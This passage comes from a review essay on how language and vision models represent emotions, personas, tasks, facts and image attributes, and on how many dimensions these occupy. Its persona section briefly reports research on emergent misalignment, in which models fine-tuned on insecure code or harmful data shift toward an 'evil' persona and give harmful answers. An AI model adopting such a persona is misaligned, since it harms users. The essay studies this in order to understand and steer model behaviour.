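The choice of stories mattered more for arousal than the choice of model. Arousal was stronger in both models with Gemma's stories, which rules out the explanation that each model represents arousal best in its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and include more physical signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a researcher who used only Apertus's stories could easily and wrongly conclude that neither model represents arousal.

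Arousal may also be spread over several components. When Sun and colleagues combined components using ridge regression (a regression that penalises large weights), the correlation in Llama rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for arousal and from 0.89 to 0.97 for valence. With only 27 emotions, some of this improvement could be due to chance, since an unpenalised regression on ten components would reach a correlation of about 0.62 with random ratings. Applying the fitted directions to other words is a better test. On 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a general arousal direction is still much weaker than the evidence for valence.

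Even valence isn't always the first component. In Gemma-4-E4B, its correlation with the first component fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors barely changed between layers, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the information about valence. Two components with similar variance may have swapped places. In Apertus, there was almost no correlation in the first half of the network, then a sharp rise around layer 20. Studying only a late layer of Gemma or an early layer of Apertus would have missed the axis that is clearest in the rest of the evidence.

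### Are two dimensions enough?

Fitting directions for valence and arousal can't show that emotions have only two dimensions. The regression Sun and colleagues used returns one direction for each set of ratings, however many dimensions the emotion vectors fill.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem, because neither of the two sizes it gives for emotion space measures rank. The researchers took words that people associate with 26 emotions in English and in Chinese, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features the words activated in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In Gemma, this gave an English "emotion space" of 8,249 features. That count includes every feature that any of the words activated, so it grows with the number of words. The researchers then used the emotion labels to compress the features into three dimensions,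 a number they chose in advance. All three dimensions correlated with both valence and arousal. The study is more useful as evidence that the link with valence and arousal also holds in Chinese.

The main evidence against a two-dimensional account comes from *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026). Choi and Weber also used GoEmotions, but they asked the models to name the emotion in each comment and kept only those the models labelled correctly. This left enough examples for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Mistral-7B. For every pair of emotions, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. They then used classical multidimensional scaling, which places the emotions as points in a space so that the distances between them match the probe distances as closely as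 possible.

The first two dimensions of this space matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, and the larger LLaMA-3-70B showed the same general pattern. But the participation ratio was about 17 out of a possible 19 in Gemma and between 9 and 14 out of a possible 15 in Mistral, so the emotions were spread over nearly as many dimensions as their number allows. Choi and Weber conclude that the geometry is diffuse, with no fixed low rank. They did find that one axis, probably valence, stood out in 16 of Gemma's layers.

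Their distance measure may account for some of this spread. A probe's accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, and Gemma's probes averaged over 90 per cent at every layer. Once two emotions are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart hardly changes the accuracy, so joy may appear about as far from anger as from sadness or fear. If all 20 emotions were the same distance apart, they would form a regular simplex, with a participation ratio of 19. Mistral's probes were less accurate and its participation ratio was lower, which fits this explanation. But Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold when they measure distance by the cosine between average activations, which has no such ceiling.

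The studies also disagree about the shape that emotions make in the valence–arousal plane. Sun and colleagues describe a circle, as in an influential psychological model from 1980. They measure circularity by dividing the emotions' mean distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This gives 4.1 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would also score about 2.8, so the Qwen3-14B score is not evidence of a ring.

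Choi and Weber found a V instead, with neutral at the bottom and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. More recent psychological work also supports this shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. In a V, arousal depends largely on how far valence is from neutral. Measuring distances along the V worked better than ordinary scaling for arranging the emotions on a single line, but made little difference in two or more dimensions. The apparent second dimension may therefore be partly the bend in a single curved one.

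A model can represent the same emotion more than once. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they chose the two speakers' emotions independently, then extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for each emotion were nearly orthogonal, but the pattern of similarities between emotions was almost the same in both sets. The sets didn't depend on which speaker was the human and which was the AI assistant. Together, they could span up to twice as many dimensions as one set alone. They could also span fewer, because the vector for joy in one set might overlap with the vector for sadness in the other. The principal angles between the two subspaces would show how much they overlap.

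### What does agreement with human psychology show?

Several of these studies used language models for part of their evidence. Claude wrote the stories that defined its own emotion vectors. If it associates anger with slammed doors and clenched fists, it will include those details in angry stories and represent them in a similar way when it processes the stories. The vectors might then reflect how the model tends to depict emotions. Sun and colleagues used human writing but took their valence and arousal ratings from the models, which could make the representations look more orderly than an outside standard would.

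These worries don't matter much for valence. It appears with stories from three models, with Reddit comments that people wrote and labelled, and with words from human association data. When Sun and colleagues replaced the models' ratings with human ones, the correlation for valence stayed at 0.97, and the correlation for arousal improved in all three models, reaching 0.95 in Llama. The valence directions from the two kinds of rating were nearly parallel, with cosines above 0.90. The lower bound on the cosines for arousal was only 0.65, so the choice of ratings made more difference there.

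The agreement is weaker evidence about how the models work. Language models learn from human writing, in which pleasant words tend to appear in different contexts from unpleasant ones, so a model that captures word statistics well could have a valence axis without any mechanism specific to emotion. Evaluation is already the leading component in Gemma 3's embedding matrix, before the first layer. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that a simple embedding model might show the same structure they found, and they treat the geometry as a check that their vectors match their labels. They also stress that the geometry doesn't show that the model feels anything.

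The components also depend on the list of words. Most of the 171 emotions are clearly pleasant or unpleasant, so we should expect valence to be the largest difference between them. With a list of only unpleasant emotions, the first component might instead separate fear from anger, or sadness from both. To show that valence and arousal are the main axes of a model's emotion space, and not just of a particular list, researchers would have to vary the list and see which components remain.

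Human ratings on two scales also can't reveal a third dimension, however well they match the first two. A direct test would be to keep only the first two components of the emotion vectors, much as Feucht and colleagues did with their lenses. If the shortened vectors for "afraid" and "angry" could still be used to distinguish frightened text from angry text and to steer the model towards the intended emotion, two dimensions would be enough for those emotions.

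## How many dimensions do personas and character traits fill?

A persona is a character that a language model takes on when it writes, such as a pirate, a tutor or a helpful assistant. A model learns to imitate many characters by training on large amounts of text, and a later stage, post-training, makes one of them the default, which researchers call the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 275 characters from each of three models and found that between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. That is fewer than one might expect, because each character combines knowledge, values, moods and a way of speaking, and so several hundred characters could fill many more dimensions than emotions do.

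### Building a vector for each role

The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, the procedure had five steps:

1. List 275 human and non-human roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and write five system prompts (instructions at the start of a conversation) for each. Claude Sonnet 4 helped with the list and wrote the prompts.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions in every role, for example how it views people who take credit for others' work. With five prompts, this gives 1,200 responses per role.
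3. Have another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge each response as fully role-playing (with no mention of being an AI), somewhat role-playing (still an AI, but with some of the role's attributes) or neither. Discard the last group, and drop any role with fewer than ten responses in both of the others.
4. Average the residual stream at the middle layer over all response tokens, separately for the two groups. The role "robot" can therefore produce two vectors, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".
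5. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors and run PCA.

The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the participation ratio, which follows from the other two columns. If k components hold 70 per cent of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most about k/0.49.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance | Participation ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 8 |
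| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 38 |

The first component ran from characters like "bohemian", "trickster" and "ghost" to roles like "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant". Different models have unrelated coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared components across models by their cosines with each role. For the first component, these cosines correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, where it separated collectives like "swarm" from individuals like "teenager". In Gemma, it ran from informal to systematic roles and correlated below 0.61 with the other two models. For the third component, even Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and neither had much in common with Gemma.

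### The Assistant Axis

To find the Assistant in this space, Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 responses with neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", or no system prompt at all. They placed the average activation for these responses on a scale for each component, with the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1. The average was within 0.03 of one end on the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end on the next nine.

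This suggested that the first component measures how similar a character is to the Assistant, so they defined an Assistant Axis directly, as the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are large for a space of thousands of dimensions, but at a cosine of 0.71 the two directions are still 45 degrees apart, and about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the first component.

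The first component also doesn't always match the axis. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model from the same family, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis as a difference of means. They use the axis to keep models in character by limiting how far activations can move along it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses persona components as inputs for probes.

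To test whether post-training created this structure, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. They gave it the responses that the post-trained version had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axes probably come from the original training text.

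I find this only partly convincing, because both networks process the same text. A bard's answers differ from an analyst's in vocabulary and rhythm, and two closely related networks would probably represent those differences similarly, whether or not the base model uses the same axes for the characters it generates. Steering gives more direct evidence. Adding the Assistant Axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B shifted completions of "My job is to" towards supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and away from religious purposes.

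### Traits instead of roles

Lu and colleagues repeated the study with 240 character traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". Each trait had five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of responses had scores that differed by 50 or more. Each trait vector is the average activation with the trait encouraged minus the average with it discouraged. This makes a trait vector closer to a standard concept direction than a role vector is.

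It took four components to explain 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The first component separated calm, methodical and conscientious traits from flippant, mercurial and bitter ones. The components were more similar across models for traits than for roles, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examined a different set of traits. The first two components of its 385 trait directions held 37 and 22 per cent of the variance, and the third held less than 10, which puts the participation ratio between about 4.4 and 5.4. The first two components are intellectual competence and interpersonal warmth, and they closely match those that Rosenberg and colleagues found in people's impressions of personality. Neither is quite the calm-to-reactive axis that came first in the 240-trait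 study. Both sets of traits are low-dimensional, but the leading axis depends on the list of traits and the method.

### Four dimensions or nineteen?

A model that needs more components to reach 70 per cent of the variance can still have a lower effective dimension, so the range from 4 to 19 doesn't show how much the models differ. Suppose Llama's first component held 40 per cent of the variance and the next 18 shared another 30 per cent equally. Llama would need 19 components to reach 70 per cent, but its participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, would be only about 6. If Gemma's first four components shared 70 per cent equally, its ratio would be about 8.

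The counts rise with model size. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern for emotions: the first component explained a smaller share of the variance in larger models. But the participation ratio rose by only about 1.5, and an estimate of local dimension based on each vector's two nearest neighbours stayed near 4.3 at every size. The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between the three persona models, which come from different companies and produced different numbers of usable vectors. The trait counts of 4, 4 and 7 vary much less, so part of the range in persona counts probably comes from how the models responded to the role prompts.

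### Could the method concentrate the variance?

The biggest concern is that a role can have separate vectors for "fully" and "somewhat" role-playing. Each role can produce at most two vectors, so at least 173 of the 275 roles must appear twice in Gemma's data, 188 in Qwen's and 102 in Llama's. The two versions differ in whether the model still presents itself as an AI, which is very close to the distinction that the first component is supposed to have revealed.

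Suppose, for example, that every role has both versions and the same shift separates each pair. If the shift is as long as a typical role's distance from the average role, it adds a quarter to the total variance, all along one axis, which then accounts for at least a fifth of the new total. If the shift is twice as long, the axis accounts for at least half. The first component would then point towards the Assistant even if the characters themselves had no such axis in common.

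The trait study had no such split and still produced few dimensions and an Assistant-like first component, so the split can't be the whole explanation. Running the role PCA on only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much of the first component remains.

Asking every role the same questions makes the comparison between roles fairer, because the topics average out and the remaining differences come mostly from attitude and style. The filter undoes some of this balance, since a role that passed the judge on only a few questions has a vector that partly reflects those questions. In ordinary use, people ask a chef about food and a lawyer about contracts, so personas and topics vary together and would probably take up more dimensions.

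The roles and prompts may narrow the space further. Claude wrote them, so the vectors reflect how Claude typically portrays a bohemian or a leviathan, and stock characters probably differ in fewer ways than real people do. The role list also includes near-synonyms, such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "examiner", or "ghost" and "wraith", which lower the effective dimension as synonyms did among emotions. The trait list includes near-opposites, such as "calm" and "temperamental". If their vectors are roughly opposite, the pair adds about one dimension rather than two.

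A different list of personas can change what the axes mean as well as how many there are. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) included writing styles among its personas, and its third component separated a persona that used emoji from one that used capital letters. All three models in the Assistant Axis study received the same prompts, so their strong agreement on the first component doesn't show that it would persist with a different list.

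Sampling noise, by contrast, would raise the dimension count, because it spreads over many dimensions. A role could qualify with as few as ten responses, and an average over ten responses has about 120 times the noise variance of an average over 1,200, if the responses are independent.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 prompts describing personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, without using shared questions or generated responses. They used the participation ratio to compare the original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated topics.

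At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Moving every persona by the same vector would leave the ratio unchanged, so the drop means the personas moved relative to one another. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only half a percentage point, and each came from a single training run. This is modest evidence that further training can change the dimension of persona space.

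### What is in the other 30 per cent?

A low-dimensional fit can work well overall and still miss most of what distinguishes a particular role. Lu and colleagues centred the role vectors but did not scale them to equal length, so roles far from the average influence the fit more. The top components might capture very little of a role near the average. Small components may also be needed to tell a reviewer from an examiner, or a ghost from a wraith, because the large ones place these pairs close together.

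The first axis misses some differences that matter for behaviour. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across conversations that began with different roles, position on the Assistant Axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to a later question, so it accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The difference between angel and demon might lie in the second or third component, or in the remaining 30 per cent.

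Some of the remainder is surely noise. The results support a few strong axes of variation among these 275 roles, but they don't show that four coordinates, or even nineteen, are enough to specify a character. Showing that would require comparing split halves of the responses and reconstructing held-out families of roles.

Across 18,777 Assistant responses from real chats, persona components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the activation variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. Some of the variance that the components do account for may not reflect persona either, because activations along an axis that separates bards from analysts will also differ between poetry and technical prose, whichever persona is speaking.

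### Persona space and the question of where a mind is

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use this geometry to address the philosophical question of which entities have minds, if language models have anything like minds. One candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs through a single conversation, on whatever hardware. But an instance's character can change partway through the conversation, along with its apparent beliefs and values. Beckmann and Butlin propose two alternatives based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation can contain several minds in turn. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears, so the same mind can be present in many conversations.

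To play this role, personas need to be more than names for temporary styles. Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors together form one structured space, in which an instance's combination of positions specifies its general character. One dimension could not capture the range of characters, and a space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have hardly any structure. They see the counts of 4, 8 and 19 as a promising middle ground, but note that the evidence comes from one study of fairly small open models. They describe the PCA as using 275 points, one per role, but it actually used between 377 and 463 vectors. This matters because a role that appears twice, once as an AI and once not, does not fit well as a single point in a space of characters.

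Beckmann and Butlin recognise that a small number of dimensions also isn't enough for either view. If characters shade gradually into each other, any boundary between two minds would be arbitrary. They therefore add the hypothesis that persona space contains separate regions that a model tends to move into and stay in.

PCA can't test this hypothesis because it uses only the variances and correlations of the vectors. Points spread evenly over a disc and points in three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle both have equal variance along two axes. Their spectra therefore have the same shape, even though only the clusters form separate regions. Evidence for regions would have to come from gaps between clusters or from tracking where activations go after a perturbation.

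Beckmann and Butlin cite three likely regions: the Assistant, an "evil" persona that appears in emergent misalignment, and a persona that claims to be conscious. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data, such as bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, move in similar directions, which suggests that they converge on the evil persona. There is also evidence that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has brought out this persona.

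The evidence for a sticky Assistant region is less clear. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues could predict a response's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but could hardly predict the change in position from the previous response (R² of 0.10). They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on the model's earlier position, which should matter a lot in a sticky region. The conclusion isn't decisive, because each message also depends on the conversation so far.

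Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model also uses this axis to represent the user during the user's turns. They replayed a conversation about AI consciousness with Qwen 3 32B and kept the activations near the Assistant end of the axis while the model wrote its replies. This barely changed the positions measured on the user's messages. They call the experiment preliminary, but if they are right, a position on the axis identifies a persona of the model only on tokens that the model wrote.

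The model-persona view requires personas that researchers can recognise again in other conversations, which is difficult unless personas occupy separate regions of persona space. The instance-persona view requires only some way to tell when one persona has replaced another, such as a move between regions. Neither view strictly requires persona space to have few dimensions, since separate, stable regions could also exist in a space with several hundred. Fewer dimensions would mainly make the regions easier to describe and to use in predicting what a model will do.

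## Do facts, languages and image attributes share one space or occupy separate ones?

Facts, languages and image attributes seem to occupy mostly separate spaces, although the evidence comes from different networks, whose activation spaces can't be compared directly. Researchers often find that a family of related concepts, such as the positions an object can take in an image, spans only a few dimensions, and directions from different families tend to overlap little. Languages are the main exception, because they can take up a large part of the space and overlap with the directions that represent meaning.

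### A small subspace for tasks

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", a model may complete "Egypt →" with "Cairo". *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* tests whether information about the task lies in a small subspace.

The theory behind the test describes a simplified learner. Each example is a vector x of d numbers with a label y = w·x, so the weight vector w defines the task. The paper assumes that every task in a family has the form w = Uβ, where U has r orthonormal columns and r is much smaller than d. The label then depends only on the r coordinates in Uᵀx. If the learner estimates w by ridge regression, its prediction is exactly the sum of a regression on those r coordinates and a leakage term. The regression's error depends on r, not d. The leakage comes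 from correlations between those r coordinates and the rest. If these correlations arise only by chance in a finite sample, the upper bound on the leakage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Low rank is an assumption of this theory, so an experiment is needed to show whether a real network has such a subspace. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of a single relation, such as country to capital, from a set of 34. They also made corrupted prompts that hid the relation, for example by shuffling the answers. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied part of the last token's state at layer 30 of 32 from the clean run into the corrupted run for the same question.

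To choose which part to copy, they computed the covariance between the activations and the output vectors of the correct answers, and took its SVD. They kept enough axes to account for 98 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values, which gave 68 to 73 dimensions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for this experiment and two later ones.

| Model and task | Subspace | Baseline | Clean prompt | Subspace patched | Complement patched |
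|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, relations | 73 of 4,096 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, relations | 45 of 3,584 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, French or Spanish | 92 of 4,096 | about 0 | 73.0 | 29.6 | 0.7 |

In the first experiment, the 73 dimensions restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, and the other 4,023 restored none. In a related test, the researchers took a question about one relation and patched in the state from a question about the same subject but a different relation. Patching the learned subspace switched the answer to the second relation 58.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for a subspace from an unrelated task, about the same as the 2.5 per cent without patching. The size of the learned subspace therefore doesn't explain its effect.

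Activations outside the subspace also affect accuracy, though. In another test, the researchers took prompts without examples and added the change in activations that examples produce. Adding the part of this change outside the subspace gave 39 per cent accuracy with one example and 58 per cent with twelve, compared with 51 and about 66 per cent for the part inside.

The number of dimensions also depends on how much data the researchers used to estimate the subspace. It fell from 69 to 61 as they added data, then stayed at 61 or 62. They attribute the fall to noise, which adds spurious axes when data are scarce. Varying the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12 made little difference.

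### Does the subspace hold the task or the answer?

The averages for 34 relations can span at most 34 dimensions, so a subspace of 61 or more dimensions must also contain differences within relations. These are probably differences between answers, because the researchers used the answers' output vectors to find the axes and layer 30 is close to the output.

The language experiment supports this suspicion. Its prompts paired English words with French or Spanish translations without naming the language, so the model had to infer it. The averages for two languages differ along a single dimension, but the method selected 92 dimensions, more than it selected for 34 relations. Since the count rose when the task had fewer possible values, it probably measures the variety of answers. Patching the 92 dimensions restored 40.5 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the clean prompt, and even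 patching the whole state restored only 72 per cent.

The patching tests can't show whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer, because both runs concern the same subject. If the clean state already contains "Cairo", copying it will produce "Cairo" whether or not the subspace represents "capital of". Activations in the subspace cluster by relation and not by prompt format, but the names of capitals probably have similar output vectors, so the activations would cluster this way even if the subspace held only answers. A better test would patch the subspace from a question about Egypt into a run about Japan. The result should be "Tokyo" if the subspace holds the relation and "Cairo" if it holds the answer.

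Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, ran a similar test on a different kind of information, using prompts that listed facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asked what one of the people eats. Zhou copied the last token's whole state into a prompt with different names and foods. If the original question was about the second fact, the model tended to answer with the second food in the new list. The answer matched the original fact's position in 80.9 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 72.0 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 51.3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers where Zhou copied it, the state therefore indicates which fact to read, and the model takes the food from the rest of the prompt.

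Zhou calls the part of the state that depends on position a fact address, and proposes that

h = c + aₚ + error,

where c depends on the prompt and aₚ depends only on the position p of the fact in question. Switching the question from the first fact to the second should then move the state by a₂ − a₁ in every prompt, and reversing the order of the facts should reverse the movement. The average movements for the two orders did point in nearly opposite directions, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in the three models. Adding an average movement from other prompts made the model answer with the intended one of four facts in 84.1, 53.9 and 36.2 per cent of cases. Random directions of the same length almost never did.

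The model seems to count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the model's state was closer to the average state for the fact's position than to the average for the name's in at least 96 per cent of cases in every model.

Near the output, the state starts to contain the answer itself. In Gemma, the average movement worked in 44.3 per cent of cases at one layer and in none at the next, where a copied state made the model begin with the original prompt's answer 67 per cent of the time. This makes it more likely that the 73-dimensional subspace, which also comes from a late layer, holds answers as well as relations.

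### Low rank compared with what?

The evidence for a low-rank address space is that different prompts share the same three dimensions. Finding three dimensions is not in itself evidence of low rank, because the differences between four fact addresses can span at most three. The space that Zhou estimated from some prompts held 69 per cent of the squared length of the movements in new prompts in Qwen, 33 per cent in Gemma and 52 per cent in Llama, whereas a random three-dimensional space would hold 0.1 per cent. Even the best three-dimensional space would hold at most 8 percentage points more than Zhou's, so most of the movement in Gemma lies outside any three-dimensional space.

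Longer lists are more informative about rank. In lists of up to eight facts, later addresses lie closer and closer together. This uneven spacing keeps the effective dimension below the maximum of seven. It also affects steering, because addresses far from their neighbours were easier to reach.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues found that concept hierarchies occupy about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. They studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan", at a later layer. They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent.

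They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 52 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 29 to 47 per cent for simple averages of the children's activations. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model prefer the new parent in 35 to 67 per cent of cases.

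The 150 to 250 dimensions are the rank at which the inverted map worked best, not the rank of the parent directions. This is a functional rank, like the 256 that Feucht and colleagues found for word analogies. In the hierarchy of people, for example, the directions for the 35 narrower categories, such as baseball player, and the 6 broader ones, such as athlete, can span at most 41 dimensions. Lowering the map's rank also removes noise, so the best rank partly reflects how noisy the estimate is.

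Image attributes are a clearer case of low rank. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied image encoders, which turn an image into a vector called an embedding. Their datasets contained every combination of attributes such as shape, size, colour and position, and they averaged the embeddings of all images that shared an attribute value. The averages for ten sizes could span nine dimensions, but attributes with ordered or continuous values needed at most four principal components, and often no more than two.

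Unordered attributes such as shape needed more dimensions than ordered ones such as size. This is unsurprising, because sizes can lie along a line or a gentle curve, but shapes have no natural order.

These averages describe only part of each embedding. After whitening, adding up one vector per attribute explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in the dimensions that linear probes used. The rest includes interactions between attributes, such as a colour change that affects squares and hearts differently.

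Languages could in theory be just as compact. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* proves that the number of dimensions needed for languages grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Its construction uses separate dimensions of each text's vector for meaning and language. The language vectors must be similar enough that translations stay close together, but different enough to tell apart. The paper shows that 7,000 languages fit in 30 extra dimensions if every pair of language vectors has a cosine between 0.9 and 0.99. One dimension holds most of each vector's length, and the remainder points in a random direction in the other 29. The expected number of pairs outside the permitted range is then about 0.82, which is less than one, so some arrangement must have no such pairs.

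The researchers trained small, four-layer encoders for up to 100 languages. In these networks, the differences between translations of the same text had a far higher effective dimension, rising to about half the dimensions of the whole space as the number of languages grew.

This result is preliminary, and several choices may have raised the number. It comes from only one of the eight combinations of training and evaluation conditions. The paper calls its measure a participation ratio but computes it from unsquared singular values, as (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ². For the six example directions used earlier to compare effective dimensions, this formula gives 4.2, while the usual participation ratio gives 2.1.

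The paper also analyses differences between individual texts instead of average differences between languages, which can raise the number of dimensions, as in *Beyond Accuracy*. Average differences between 100 languages could span at most 99 dimensions, however large the network. Using them would make the comparison with the other families fairer.

### One concept with several directions

Concept directions that share a low-rank space in one dataset may not work in another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether changing a concept moves an embedding in the same direction for different kinds of image, using 46 image encoders. For the change from two to three, they used dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of image, they matched images of two with similar images of three, subtracted the embeddings, and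 measured how well each difference aligned with the average of the others. They then compared the average difference from one kind of image with the individual differences from another.

Nearly every encoder had a consistent direction within each kind of image. For the change from two to three, the alignment was better than chance in 100 per cent of cases within a kind of image but only 46.9 per cent across kinds. For dry to wet, the figures were 97.8 and 18.3 per cent. The change from ancient to modern carried over across kinds much better, at 100 and 81.7 per cent.

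Cosines measure how similar the directions are, which statistical significance does not. In one network trained by supervised classification, the average cosines for the change from two to three objects were 0.45 to 0.59 within kinds of image and no more than 0.05 across them. In SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, they were 0.65 to 0.86 within kinds and 0.17 to 0.54 across them. The cosines across kinds understate the similarity because individual differences are noisy. Dividing them by the cosines within kinds roughly corrects for this and suggests a cosine of about 0.7 between the average directions for dots and spheres in SigLIP, and about 0.1 in the supervised network.

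In the supervised network, "one more than two" therefore has close to four separate directions, one for each kind of image. A researcher who used only dots would find a one-dimensional concept, and averaging over all four kinds would hide the differences. Uselis and colleagues also found their one or two dimensions per attribute on particular datasets, and more varied images might need more. However, encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to share them more across kinds, so the directions may become less separate as encoders improve.

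### How much do families overlap?

The image attributes provide the most direct evidence of separation. Uselis and colleagues found average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different attributes, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same attribute. The average between attributes was 0.32 in an untrained encoder, so training made the attributes more orthogonal. The low cosines therefore can't be explained solely by the fact that random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

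Uselis and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. They assume that linear classifiers trained on some combinations of two-valued attributes work on every other combination, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations they were trained on. They prove that, under standard training, each embedding must then be a sum of one vector per attribute, with orthogonal directions for different attributes, so the space needs at least as many dimensions as there are attributes. Real encoders don't generalise this perfectly, but those whose embeddings were closer to this additive structure were more accurate on new combinations.

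Sakata and colleagues found that the hierarchy for each domain tends to have its own subspace, but that the hierarchies have very similar structures inside these subspaces. For example, suppose a tree of places uses the first three coordinates of a space and a tree of animals uses the next three, with the same distances between matching nodes. The two subspaces are orthogonal, and a rotation would turn one tree into the other. Despite their similar structure, the two trees need six dimensions together, and more domains would need more.

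Fact addresses are shared much more widely. Zhou estimated a separate address space for each of six relations, such as eating. The average cosine of the largest principal angle between these spaces was 0.78 to 0.89, or roughly 27 to 39 degrees. Random three-dimensional subspaces in a space of thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular. After Zhou adjusted its length, an average movement estimated only from facts about eating also worked nearly as well for other relations as their own movements did. But this sharing makes sense, because an address identifies a place in the prompt, and a list can be about anything.

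Language and meaning don't fit as easily into a pattern of separate families. In their small encoders, the multilingual researchers found that the main directions along which translations differ overlap heavily with those along which texts in one language differ, even after correcting for chance. Their own construction shows that this overlap isn't necessary. Some of it may come from imperfect alignment. If an encoder gives a sentence and its translation slightly different meanings, subtracting one vector from the other leaves part of that difference in what the method counts as language. Averaging over many texts before subtracting would remove much of this error.

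The control from the in-context learning study is weak evidence that concepts occupy separate subspaces. A subspace from an unrelated task failed to switch answers, but different tasks also have different answers, and the subspaces probably encode both the task and its answers.

Taken together, these results suggest low rank within many families and separation between most of them. But the studies used different networks, layers and ways of counting dimensions, so they can't give a total for all the families together. For two families in the same network, the number of shared dimensions is

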